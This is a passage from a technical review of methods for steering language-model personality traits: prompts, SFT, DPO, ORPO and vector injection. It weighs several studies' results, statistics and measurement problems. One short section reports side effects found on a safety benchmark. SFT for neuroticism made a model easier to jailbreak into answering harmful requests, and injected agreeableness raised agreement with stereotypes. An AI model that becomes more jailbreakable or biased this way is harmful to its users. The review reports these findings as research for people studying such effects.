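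The essay pairs differ in much more than personality. In BIG5-CHAT, both replies answer the same message, so whatever they share should roughly cancel. With the essays, one student may write about a night out and the other about calculus homework, and DPO makes writing about a night out more likely along with extraversion. Each essay is rejected about as often as it is chosen, so these incidental differences should partly cancel over the whole dataset, though perhaps not very well with fewer than 2,000 essays.

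Rajput and colleagues also tried odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds to the SFT loss a penalty that shrinks as the chosen text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and which needs no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, proposed it after they trained a small model only on chosen replies and found that the rejected replies became more likely too. The loss for one pair is

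$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w + \lambda\left[-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average probabilities per token (geometric means) that the model gives to the chosen and rejected texts, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.2. The odds are then 1 and 0.25 and their ratio is 4, so the penalty is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Rajput and colleagues list a weight of 0.1, at which the penalty adds only 0.02 to an SFT loss of 0.69.

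### What the spread measures

The three questionnaire wordings come, with one change, from *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023). Depending on the wording, the model answers with a number from 1 to 5, a phrase such as "slightly agree", or a letter from A to E. Gupta and colleagues gave the same 300 items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models in three formats and compared the mean score for each trait. The means usually differed significantly between formats, and reversing the order of the options could also change them. These models had no personality training, so the next question is whether such training brings the means closer together.

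Rajput and colleagues instead take each wording separately and calculate the spread of a model's answers over the 32 target profiles, with the target stated in the prompt. The table shows the spread before and after SFT on the essays alone.

| Model | Number | Phrase | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.86 → 1.40 | 1.65 → 1.41 | 1.88 → 1.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.90 → 1.46 | 1.91 → 1.44 | 1.78 → 1.28 |
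| Gemma 7B | 1.62 → 1.33 | 1.68 → 1.38 | 1.76 → 1.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.80 → 1.23 | 1.52 → 1.24 | 1.81 → 1.30 |

Every value falls. Including the models trained on essays and questionnaire items, the reductions range from about 15% to 33%, as Rajput and colleagues state. But they extend the claim to models trained with DPO and ORPO, although their table covers only SFT. They also refer to five models, but the table has no figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

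They call these numbers variances in the table's caption and standard deviations in the text. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so if the numbers are variances, the standard deviations fell by only about 8 to 18%. The ambiguity also affects what the untrained models seem to have been doing. Here is the spread that four imaginary models would have on a 1-to-5 scale:

| How the model answers | Variance | Standard deviation |
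|---|---|---|
| Follows every target profile to the extreme (1 or 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Picks at random from the five answers | 2 | 1.41 |
| Follows every target profile mildly (2 or 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Gives every item the same answer | 0 | 0 |

If GPT-3.5's 1.80 is a standard deviation, the untrained model gave mostly 1s and 5s in similar numbers, much like a model that follows its instructions to the extreme, and training made its answers less extreme. If 1.80 is a variance, the untrained model's answers were about as scattered as random ones, and training made them less scattered.

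On either reading, a smaller spread does not show that the trait is steadier. A good model's answers should change with the target profile, so a smaller spread over profiles could mean that the profile has less influence on the answers. A test of stability under rewording would compare trait scores across the three wordings while keeping the profile fixed. Rajput and colleagues plot standard deviations for a fixed profile, high on all five traits, but only for GPT-3.5.

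The table contains one hint that SFT made answers more stable across wordings. GPT-3.5's spread differed between wordings by up to 0.29 before training and up to 0.07 after SFT. The gap also shrank for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 7B, though it grew slightly for Gemma 2 2B. But two wordings can have equal spreads and opposite answers. For example, 1, 1, 1, 5 has the same spread as 5, 5, 5, 1.

### Steady answers without a trait

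The model in the bottom row of the table above has no spread, but also no measurable personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models without assigning a persona. Five of them, including small models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, behaved like the model in the table and returned the same number for every item. Many others leaned towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

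Meyer and colleagues separate this lean from the trait by using the reversed items. Let $F$ be the mean answer to the items that describe the high end of a trait, and $R$ the mean answer to the items that describe the low end, before any flipping. On a scale with its midpoint at 3, the estimates are

$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F+R}{2} - 3$$

A model with $F = 4.2$ and $R = 3.8$ agrees with nearly everything, so its bias is 1.0 and its trait score is a nearly neutral 3.2. A model that really had a strong trait, with $F = 4.5$ and $R = 1.5$, would have a bias of 0 and a trait score of 4.5.

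Outgoing people agree with extraverted statements and disagree with introverted ones, so $F$ and $R$ are strongly negatively correlated across people (−0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait). Across the 56 models, the correlation was positive (0.61 to 0.81). By this measure, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, but still more than the average person.

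GPT-3.5, which Rajput and colleagues trained, has shown a strong lean of this kind. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared scores on a trait's ordinary items with scores on its reversed items, after flipping the reversed scores. GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 points higher on the ordinary items, while the difference for people was close to zero.

These results are for models in their default state, and a persona prompt or fine-tuning might reduce the bias. But fine-tuning might also have narrowed the range of answers without giving the models a steadier trait. Reporting $F$ and $R$ for each profile would show whether the trait is steadier, which the spread can't show.

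Even a real gain in steadiness on the questionnaire might not carry over to other tasks. *The Personality Illusion* found that instruction tuning and similar training made models' self-reported traits significantly more stable, but the self-reports didn't reliably predict behaviour. Persona prompts moved the self-reports in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on what the models did.

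### Three profiles out of 32

To measure accuracy, Rajput and colleagues had each model answer the questionnaire for all 32 profiles, using only the number wording. A trait counts as high if its score is above 3.0 and low if it is below, and a profile counts as matched only if all five traits are right. The table below gives total matches across the four open models, out of a possible 128, where random guessing would average 4.

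| Training data | Untrained | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays only | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Essays and questionnaire items | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

No training method did better than no training. DPO had the fewest matches, but the difference between 3 and 6 matches in 128 attempts could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5, which Rajput and colleagues trained only with SFT, matched one profile before training, one after training on the essays, and two after training on the essays with questionnaire items.

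The best result in this comparison is 3 matching profiles out of 32, or 9.4%, from Gemma 7B before any training. The count fell to 2 after SFT and to 1 after either DPO or ORPO. The initial result may be luck, although Rajput and colleagues call it barely an improvement on the random baseline of 3.1%. Guessing with a 1-in-32 chance on each profile gives no matches 36% of the time, one match 37% of the time, two matches 19% of the time, and three or more about 8% of the time. Luck alone should therefore produce two or three results that good among the comparison's 31 distinct results, but there is only one.

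A model that ignored the target entirely would also score near chance. If it always gave the same answers, it would match exactly one profile. Of the 26 results for trained models, 15 are exactly one match, whereas random guessing would produce about 10 such results. This is only weak evidence that the trained models ignored the target, but it is consistent with the concern about their reduced spread.

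Rajput and colleagues also repeated the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three of the models to test whether safety training was the obstacle. Most of these also matched between zero and two profiles. The uncensored Llama 3.1 8B matched three after SFT on the essays. In the version of the experiment with questionnaire items, it matched three with every method and also without training. They conclude that safety training isn't the main obstacle. That may be right, but nearly every result is close to chance, so the comparison could hardly detect a moderate effect.

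### One trait at a time

Rajput and colleagues write that their models come close to earlier results on single traits, which they say were typically about 60 to 80% accurate. They argue that such figures overstate success, because a personality combines five traits and a model can do well on each without getting the combination right.

Much of this gap arises because a profile matches only if all five traits are right. If a model gets each trait right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, or on 10 or 11 of the 32 profiles. At 70% it would match about five, and at 60% two or three. The models actually matched between zero and three, which is consistent with a single-trait accuracy of 50 to 60%. They may therefore just be bad at predicting each trait, without any special difficulty in combining them.

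In two case studies from a different task, GPT-3.5 predicted a student's personality labels from the student's essay after SFT, and both times it got four of the five traits right. One student "had a blast" on a night out and complains that living at home makes it hard to go out. The model predicted high extraversion, but the label is low. Another student expects calculus class to be boring and hopes for no homework. The model predicted low conscientiousness, but the label is high.

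Rajput and colleagues explain that the model gave too much weight to the fun in one essay and the boredom in the other. But many human readers would probably have made the same guesses.

### Too few cues, or too little training

That fits Rajput and colleagues' explanation that accuracy was low because essays on no set topic contain too few cues to personality. Other work supports this. *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019) reports that neural networks trained to read traits from this collection averaged 58.83% accuracy at best, and the essay classifier that Li and colleagues trained did no better. *BIG5-TPoT* (2025) raises a similar concern about a newer set of 5,810 student essays. Three quarters of them have fewer than 55 sentences, and those sentences may be irrelevant to some of the 60 questionnaire items. If a classifier can barely tell an extravert's essay from an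 introvert's, a model trained to imitate the essays can learn little about extraversion from them.

But a lack of cues in the essays can't explain why the *untrained* models failed, because they hadn't trained on the essays for this task and the prompt stated the target profile. In BIG5-CHAT, a one-sentence prompt moved the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly towards whichever end of a trait was the target. That model had to portray only one trait at a time, which is easier, but portraying five seems unlikely to make a similar model do no better than guessing.

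The test's wording may partly explain the inaccurate profiles. "Positive in neuroticism" is an odd way to ask for anxiety. The scale in the number wording also runs backwards, so a model that treated 5 as agreement would get every trait wrong. Repeating the accuracy test with the other two wordings would show whether the wording affects the results.

The training task also differs from the test, since the models learned to write essays but are tested on rating statements. Even in the version with questionnaire items, the answers are part of the input and the essay is the output. Rajput and colleagues tried to address this by having the model write an essay in character before it answers, although the default settings they list for their code leave this step out.

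The training may also have been too light. For SFT, the appendix lists LoRA matrices of rank 8 on only two kinds of weight matrix, both in the attention layers (the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA on attention layers alone does worse than LoRA on all layers, even with small datasets. The appendix also lists 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. SFT has only about 620 steps (1,652 essays in batches of eight, with three passes through the data), so the learning rate would have been below its full value for about four fifths of the training. The main text instead gives a warm-up of 10%, or about 62 steps, and it's unclear which figure applies to the published results.

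Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their results can't show how much the number of matches varies between training runs. LuxProvide's *Can Large Language Models Mimic Human Personality?*, an account of the project's supercomputer use, mentions many repeat runs to explore learning rates and prompts, so the settings may not have been arbitrary. Still, *Learning Rate Matters* found that different versions of LoRA work best at different learning rates and perform about equally well once tuned, which is a reason not to rank training methods by a single setting.

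Light training can't be the whole explanation either. According to the appendix, DPO and ORPO used larger LoRA matrices on more of the network, but they matched no more profiles than SFT. Rajput and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, where their LoRA settings don't apply, and that model did no better. SFT did have some effect, reducing the spread of the answers by up to a third.

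A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. One could train the same models with the same settings on text with obvious cues, such as the BIG5-CHAT dialogues, and give them the same 32-profile test. If they still scored near chance, the essays wouldn't be the main problem. Rajput and colleagues recommend new data instead, either people's responses to specific scenarios or conversations in which a chatbot asks follow-up questions when it is unsure about a trait. According to LuxProvide, the next phase of the project will use models of up to 70 billion parameters and a separate reward model. Larger models alone may not make the answers steadier, since Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that questionnaire scores remained unstable across model sizes.

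## An evaluation in which prompting led and fine-tuning lagged

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which they presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in July 2026. They found that prompting was the most effective method overall, SFT was less effective, and DPO did poorly on most tasks. They tested written answers as well as questionnaires, and their fine-tuned models looked much better on the questionnaire than in writing.

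### Prompts, training data and vectors

The study covers eight emotions and the Big Five traits. It uses four models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The tables for all but Llama 3.1 8B cover only emotions, so the trait results seem to come from that model alone.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compare three kinds of prompt, which they illustrate with anger. The zero-shot prompt is an instruction to pretend to be a human experiencing anger. The few-shot prompt adds five statements for the model to act out, such as "You feel like yelling." The descriptive prompt merges those statements into one paragraph. Jiang and colleagues introduced this technique for personality in 2023 as Personality Prompting, or P². All three prompts name the target, and a phrase such as "very intense" or "very little" sets the strength.

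The trait data come from PERSONA, a collection of statements that Perez and colleagues published in 2023. In the example for high openness, the input is a question about whether the model agrees with "I hate new ideas and artistic things", and the target reply is "No." The models therefore learned openness from one-word answers about themselves, whereas each reply in BIG5-CHAT was a few sentences of conversation.

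Banayeeanzade and colleagues removed any role-play instructions before training, so each fine-tuned model is a single-trait variant. They used LoRA for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO and set beta to 0.1 for DPO, as Li and colleagues did. They trained for more steps to make a trait stronger.

The fourth method, vector injection, changes the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it generates text. The experimenter averages these internal activations over examples that show the trait, subtracts the average over examples that show its opposite, and so gets a direction $v$. At a chosen layer, the activation $h$ then becomes

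$$h' = h + s\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $s$ sets the strength and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. The weights stay the same, and changing $s$ requires no retraining. Banayeeanzade and colleagues inject either into all layers or into a few in the middle of the network.

Any of these methods can ruin the text if applied too strongly, so the researchers report the widest range of the trait that each one could reach without lowering text quality.

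### Three tests of the same trait

The first test is the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), also by Jiang and colleagues. It rewords ordinary questionnaire items as statements about "you", such as "You are annoyed by others' mistakes", and the model picks one of five answers from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) describes the 120-item version as equivalent to the 120-item IPIP-NEO.

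TRAIT, the second test, describes situations instead. Lee, Lim and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built its 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the BFI and a short questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. One neuroticism question is about someone who has lost their keys just before an important meeting. Each question has four answer choices, two typical of people high in the trait and two of people low in it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues drop the answer choices and have the model write one brief sentence, which GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 for the trait.

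In the third test, linguistic profiling, the model writes short essays on topics such as a stressful recent event, and a classifier scores each one from 0 to 1 for the trait. The classifier was trained on the same student essays that Rajput and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It labelled only 60.8% of held-out essays correctly, and guessing would get about half right. A difference between methods on this test could therefore reflect the classifier's errors or some habit of student writing as much as personality.

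### Results for the traits

Banayeeanzade and colleagues plot the trait scores and describe in words how the methods rank. The next table gives that ranking across all five traits.

| Test | Order of the methods | Weak spots |
|---|---|---|
| MPI | Few-shot and descriptive prompts, then zero-shot, then SFT and vector injection | SFT on agreeableness and extraversion, injection on agreeableness |
| TRAIT | Prompts, then injection into a few middle layers | Neuroticism and agreeableness, for all methods |
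| Linguistic profiling | No overall order stated | Openness |

Extraversion was examined in more detail. Of the three kinds of prompt, the few-shot prompt produced the widest gap between extraverted and introverted versions, especially in the essays. But nearly all TRAIT answers under that prompt scored 5 out of 5, so the character had little variety. Injecting vectors into a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on TRAIT and in the essays. SFT and DPO did well on the MPI but poorly on the two written tests.

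The paper is inconsistent about SFT's MPI result for extraversion. The main text calls it strong, but the appendix calls it notably weak. The appendix also reports an intensity test in which SFT separated extraverts from introverts on the MPI better than any other method. Two of the three statements favour SFT, so "weak" may be an error.

TRAIT was the hardest test. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models calm and agreeable, which made it hard to raise neuroticism or to raise agreeableness further. The questions may also be part of the problem, because one sentence of advice leaves little room to show a disagreeable personality. In one sample, the question is what to do about a teammate who hasn't done his share of a group project. The unmodified model recommended a private conversation about the impact of his behaviour and a plan for his future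 involvement. With an injection for low agreeableness, it gave nearly the same advice, but recommended clear expectations for his future involvement instead of a plan.

### Numbers from the emotion experiments

The study does print scores for emotions, and this table shows some of them for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column is the share of free-text answers that GPT-4o labelled with the target emotion. The second is how often the model picked that emotion from a list when asked how it felt.

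| Method | Free text (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, high intensity | 87.3 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Zero-shot prompt, high intensity | 77.5 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Injection into layers 16 and 17 | 74.6 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 |
| Injection into all layers, strongest | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 |

The last row shows why the quality limit matters. Strong injection can beat every prompt on free text, but the writing falls apart.

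For both traits and emotions, SFT worked best on the kind of output the model was trained to produce. The trait models were trained on yes-or-no answers, and they did well on the questionnaire but badly in writing. The SFT model in this table was trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and it did fairly well in writing but badly on multiple choice.

Another comparison in the appendix supports this, showing that the choice of data can determine whether SFT looks competitive. SFT on the rewritten sentences brought free-text success to 71.9%. With the same learning rate and number of steps, SFT on a dataset of questions about whether a statement describes the model well reached only 5.5%.

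DPO scored higher than SFT on both datasets that the two methods shared, even with a quarter of the training steps. Trained on social media posts, the dataset used for DPO in the main table above, SFT reached 33.7% and DPO 49.4%. Trained on self-descriptions, SFT reached 5.5% and DPO 14.3%. DPO's last place in the main table therefore doesn't show that it is the weaker training method.

### Turning the trait up and down

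To test control over intensity, Banayeeanzade and colleagues moved extraversion from very low to very high by changing the adverb in few-shot prompts, the strength of vector injection or the number of SFT training steps. Scores on all three tests rose in the right order with every method. SFT covered a smaller range on TRAIT but had the most distinct extremes on the MPI.

This seems to conflict with the abstract, which describes prompting as "limited in intensity control". That judgement comes mainly from the emotion experiments, where asking for "very little" of an emotion with the few-shot prompt still produced it in 76.6% of free-text answers, compared with 86.9% for "very intense". But this measure counts a mildly irritated answer and a furious one equally, so it could miss a change in intensity. The result also depends on the template. With a prompt that began "Simulate the language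 and tone of someone feeling", the figure rose from 24.4% to 86.1% over the same range of adverbs.

The researchers also served as human raters, judging which of two answers written at different intensities was more emotional. Their judgments matched the intended order more reliably with vector injection than with prompting. This is better evidence that injection gives finer control, though again only for emotions. Hitting a particular score is a separate test, and a harder one than putting scores in the right order.

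### Injection after better calibration

Blas and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, later argued that vector injection was more effective than that study's results suggested. Activations differ greatly in size between layers and models, so a strength of 5 may be large in one layer or model and negligible in another. In the emotion experiments, the useful strengths were 3 to 9 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma 3 4B. Blas and colleagues instead measure strength in multiples of half the distance between the average activations for the trait and for its opposite, and increase it until the text stops being fluent.

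With this change, injection beat P² on open-ended answers in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two beat either method alone in 13 of the 14. Prompting's lead over injection in the earlier study therefore came partly from how the experimenters searched for settings. No one has rerun these tests on SFT or DPO with a similar change.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that its Big Five steering vectors could shift questionnaire answers, but that other text in the prompt could easily override their effect.

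### Side effects by method

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested the steered models on TrustLLM, a benchmark for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Each method had its own side effects. Injecting high agreeableness made the model agree with stereotypes more often. SFT for neuroticism made it easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering a harmful request. Prompting for openness improved its awareness of privacy.

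Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors. Several tests use another language model as the judge, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that such judges have difficulty grading very emotional answers. For example, a cheerful reply corrected a misconception about crime in Berlin, but the judge failed it for dwelling on how joyful the fall of the Wall had been.

### Searching for a better prompt

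Every prompt so far was written once and then tested. Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-LLM*, instead used an automatic search. Llama 3.1 8B plays two roles in it, writing the prompts and answering the test under them. The search for one trait runs as follows:

1. The model answers TRAIT questions under each candidate prompt, and each prompt gets a score.
2. A new request to the model lists the three best prompts so far with their scores, along with some sample situations.
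3. The model writes eight new prompts, and the loop returns to the first step.

For openness, extraversion and neuroticism, the search ran for 25 steps and produced 200 prompts. Prompts for conscientiousness and agreeableness stopped improving early, so those searches ran for 15 steps and produced 120 prompts. The search used 200 questions per trait and left 800 for the final test. The sample situations omit answer options to hide the test's multiple-choice format from the prompt writer.

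The model gets credit for a question only if it chooses an answer typical of the trait in both the original wording and a paraphrase. If it chose such an answer on 700 of the 800 original questions, but did so again on the paraphrases of only 640 of those, it would score 640/800 = 0.80.

The resulting prompts are more like short stories than lists of adjectives. In one late prompt for extraversion, a backyard party grows into a neighbourhood celebration and its host discovers a gift for bringing people together.

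Dai and colleagues compared the best prompts with two written in advance, the P² paragraph and a description based on the BFI. Each cell shows the TRAIT score, which runs from 0 to 1, followed by the MPI score.

| Target | No prompt | BFI description | P² | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 / 3.4 | 0.71 / 3.9 | 0.82 / 4.0 | 0.85 / 4.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.62 / 3.7 | 0.92 / 4.7 | 0.92 / 4.5 | 0.92 / 4.7 |
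| Extraversion | 0.29 / 3.5 | 0.68 / 4.6 | 0.63 / 4.8 | 0.72 / 4.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.51 / 3.6 | 0.78 / 4.5 | 0.75 / 4.7 | 0.79 / 4.7 |
| Neuroticism | 0.16 / 2.8 | 0.43 / 4.1 | 0.25 / 4.3 | 0.87 / 4.6 |

The optimized prompt had the highest TRAIT score for every trait, but the margins for conscientiousness and agreeableness were only about two questions out of 800. Nearly all of the improvement was in neuroticism, where the score rose from 0.43 to 0.87.

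That result bears on the difficulty Banayeeanzade and colleagues had with neuroticism. P² failed here too, on the same model, but a different prompt largely fixed the problem, so prior training hadn't made the model incapable of choosing anxious responses. However, choosing a response from a list is easier than writing one, and nobody has tried the optimized prompt on the free-text version of TRAIT.

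The prompt was optimized for TRAIT scores, so the MPI is the more independent check. On the MPI, the optimized prompt did best on openness and neuroticism and came slightly behind the best existing prompt on the other three traits. Its average was 4.57, compared with 4.46 for P². When Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the MPI questions, an unprompted model's trait scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.44. They averaged over 15 orders, which would leave an uncertainty of about 0.11 (0.44/√15) for each trait, so the smaller differences may be noise.

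The advantage also depends on the model. The Llama prompts averaged 0.70 on TRAIT when Dai and colleagues gave them to Mistral 7B, compared with 0.55 for the BFI description. On Gemma 3 27B, the two kinds of prompt tied at 0.90, and a new search with that model brought no improvement. On Gemma 3 1B, every prompt lowered the average score, possibly because the model couldn't use a personality description.

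Profile-LLM shows that hand-written prompts can leave a lot of room for improvement, at least for neuroticism. It includes no fine-tuned model, so it can't show that an optimized prompt beats training. It also targets only the high end of each trait, while Li and colleagues' gains from training came at the low levels.

### Why the ranking differs from BIG5-CHAT

The clearest difference is whether the trained models also received a trait prompt during the test. Li and colleagues compared training plus a trait prompt with a prompt alone, whereas Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared training alone with a prompt. Without the trait's name, BIG5-CHAT's 70B SFT model had a much smaller separation on the BFI than the untrained model had with a one-sentence prompt. Removing the name was therefore enough to reverse the ranking within BIG5-CHAT, although this is an imperfect test because those models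 were trained to expect the name.

Prompt strength can also be partly tested as an explanation. The main comparison in BIG5-CHAT uses a one-sentence prompt, and the best of the paper's longer prompts equalled or beat training on every questionnaire. Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found that few-shot and descriptive prompts did better than zero-shot ones on the MPI. But even their zero-shot prompt beat SFT on that test, so prompt strength can't explain everything.

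The few-shot prompts also differed between the two studies. In BIG5-CHAT, the examples replaced the trait's name and worked badly. In the later study, the examples describe the character directly and accompany an instruction that names the target.

Training data probably matter a great deal, but for traits this is still a conjecture. The emotion experiments show that changing the data can raise SFT's free-text result from 5.5% to 71.9%. No one has run the equivalent experiment for personality, which would train separate copies of the same model on PERSONA and the BIG5-CHAT dialogues, without a trait prompt, and give both the same tests. The poor written results for SFT and DPO may therefore be due more to the one-word answers in the training data than to fine-tuning itself.

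Model size could also contribute. In BIG5-CHAT, SFT's clearest questionnaire gains were on the 70B model, and on the 8B model it barely beat a one-sentence prompt. If Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested traits only on an 8B model, they would have been less likely to find an advantage for training. In their emotion tests, however, prompting also led on Llama 3.1 70B, where the few-shot prompt reached 89.5% on free text and SFT at most 62.3%. Whether prompting would also lead for traits on a model that size is unknown.

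The choice of questionnaire is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the MPI and the IPIP-NEO are so similar. The tests of writing differ much more. DPO came out ahead in BIG5-CHAT when scored by a classifier trained on the same Facebook posts that had shaped DPO's training data. It did poorly in the later study when scored by GPT-4o and a classifier trained on unrelated essays. This could be because the first classifier favoured DPO, or because one-word answers are bad training for essays. Using both classifiers to score the writing of both studies' trained models would help to tell these explanations apart.

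## Setting a trait to a chosen intermediate level

Most of the results so far are for the two ends of a scale, but a mildly reserved tutor, or a set of simulated survey respondents who resemble real people, requires scores like 2.6 or 3.7. These are harder to produce than a 5.0 because a model can miss them by showing too much of the trait as well as too little. When the target is 5.0, a model that overdoes extraversion still scores 5.0, since the questionnaire has no higher answer.

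An intermediate score is also ambiguous. Suppose a model's answers to nine agreeableness items are six 4s and three 3s, after the reversed items are flipped. Its mean is 3.7. Six 5s and three 1s give the same mean, but suggest that the model is erratic rather than moderately agreeable.

### Order, error, range and leakage

Control over a trait's level has several parts, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

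A method gets the order right if asking for more of a trait produces more of it. Researchers usually report this as a correlation between requested and measured levels. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if every higher request gives a higher score, whatever the size of the steps. Pearson's correlation is 1 only if the scores also rise in a straight line.

Error is the distance from the target. The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

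$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - t_i)^2}$$

Here $t_i$ is a requested level, $m_i$ the level measured, and $n$ the number of requests.

A method's usable range is the gap between the lowest and highest scores it can produce, which is the trait separation at the method's most extreme settings. Leakage is an unrequested change in another trait, such as a rise in agreeableness after a request for more extraversion. A little leakage may be realistic, since the traits correlate in people.

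The following numbers are invented. Two models receive requests for five levels of extraversion:

| Requested level | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Both models put the levels in the correct order, so their rank correlations are 1, but both miss every target. Model A has a Pearson correlation of 0.99, but its scores span a range of only 1.0, so it can't reach 3.7. Its error is 1.05, compared with 1.41 for a model that always scored 3.0 whatever level was requested. Model B has a range of 3.8 and a lower error, 0.86, but its scores fall mostly near the low or high end. Its Pearson correlation is still 0.90, even though it misses the 3.0 target by 1.6.

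### Graded adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues set the level of a trait by putting a qualifier before each adjective in the prompt. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and its preprint describes a list of 104 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative". The qualifiers give nine levels. Level 1 is "extremely silent", level 4 "a bit silent", level 5 "neither silent nor talkative", and level 9 "extremely talkative". A prompt for level 4 extraversion describes someone who is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on through the list.

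With five traits at nine levels and 50 short biographies, each model took the 300-item questionnaire 2,250 times. In 11 of the 12 models, the rank correlation between requested level and score averaged at least 0.80. The range varied much more, as these examples show:

| Model and trait | Rank correlation | Median score at level 1 | Median score at level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, extraversion | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.90 |
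| GPT-4o mini, openness | 0.97 | 1.10 | 3.38 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B, openness | 0.93 | 2.34 | 3.88 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, extraversion | 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.10 |

GPT-4o mini's openness scores follow the order of the requested levels almost perfectly, but asking it to be "extremely" open gives a score not far above the midpoint. At least at the upper end, it has the same problem as the hypothetical Model A.

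The nine levels have no target scores, so there is no error to calculate. A user could measure the score at each level once and pick the level closest to 3.7. For GPT-4o's extraversion, the steps between levels would average about 0.5, so if they were even, some level would always be within about 0.25 of the target.

Prompting for one trait usually had only modest effects on the others. In one 62-billion-parameter model, median openness stayed near 3.00 while the prompts changed other traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more than openness did, though less than when they were the target. Control weakened when the prompt set all five traits to extremes at once. For the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, the average range was 3.67 when prompts set one trait at a time and 2.53 when they set all five. Serapio-García and colleagues didn't test intermediate levels of several traits together,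 which a realistic personality would need.

There is good evidence that the levels also keep their order in writing, outside a questionnaire. Four models wrote social media updates from the same prompts, and a separate tool trained on such updates estimated the writer's traits. The average rank correlation between requested and estimated levels was between 0.68 and 0.82 for each model.

Later work hasn't always used the middle of the scale. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* borrows the adjectives but uses them only with the qualifier "extremely", to get the strongest response. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, aimed to control trait intensity because they found existing methods too coarse. Its adjectives cover the sixteen traits of a different personality model.

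### Numbers in the prompt

A more direct way to request a level is to state it as a number. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, define each trait in the prompt, describe how it shows in behaviour, and give it a value such as 70 out of 100. They tested this method, called Big5-Scaler, by raising one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 while holding the other four at 50.

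Most Pearson correlations between requested values and questionnaire scores were above 0.85, which Cho and Cheong take as evidence of proportional control. But a model that scored 1 for every requested value up to 40 and 5 for every value from 50 would have a correlation of 0.87, so only the higher correlations rule out such a switch. Phi-4 with the shortest prompt had the highest correlations, from 0.91 to 0.99 across five traits and two questionnaires.

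Llama 3 8B was much less predictable. On the 120-item questionnaire, its correlation for openness was −0.24 with the shortest prompt and 0.89 with a more detailed one. For conscientiousness, it was 0.74 with the shortest prompt and 0.03 with the detailed one.

Cho and Cheong tried scales with maximum values of 10, 25, 50 and 100, and in most settings the error was lowest with 10. So asking for "7 out of 10" may be more reliable than asking for "70 out of 100", even though both ask for the same level.

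Cho and Cheong also tried to copy real people. They put the questionnaire scores of seventeen graduate students into the prompts. The error between each student and the matching model was about 1.8, which they compare with roughly 2.0 for random scores. If these errors are on the 1-to-5 scale, the result is poor. A model that always scored 3 could have an error of 1.8 only if most of the students were near 1 or 5. Few people are that extreme on most traits, so scoring every student 3 on every trait would probably have been more accurate.

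### What high and low labels leave out

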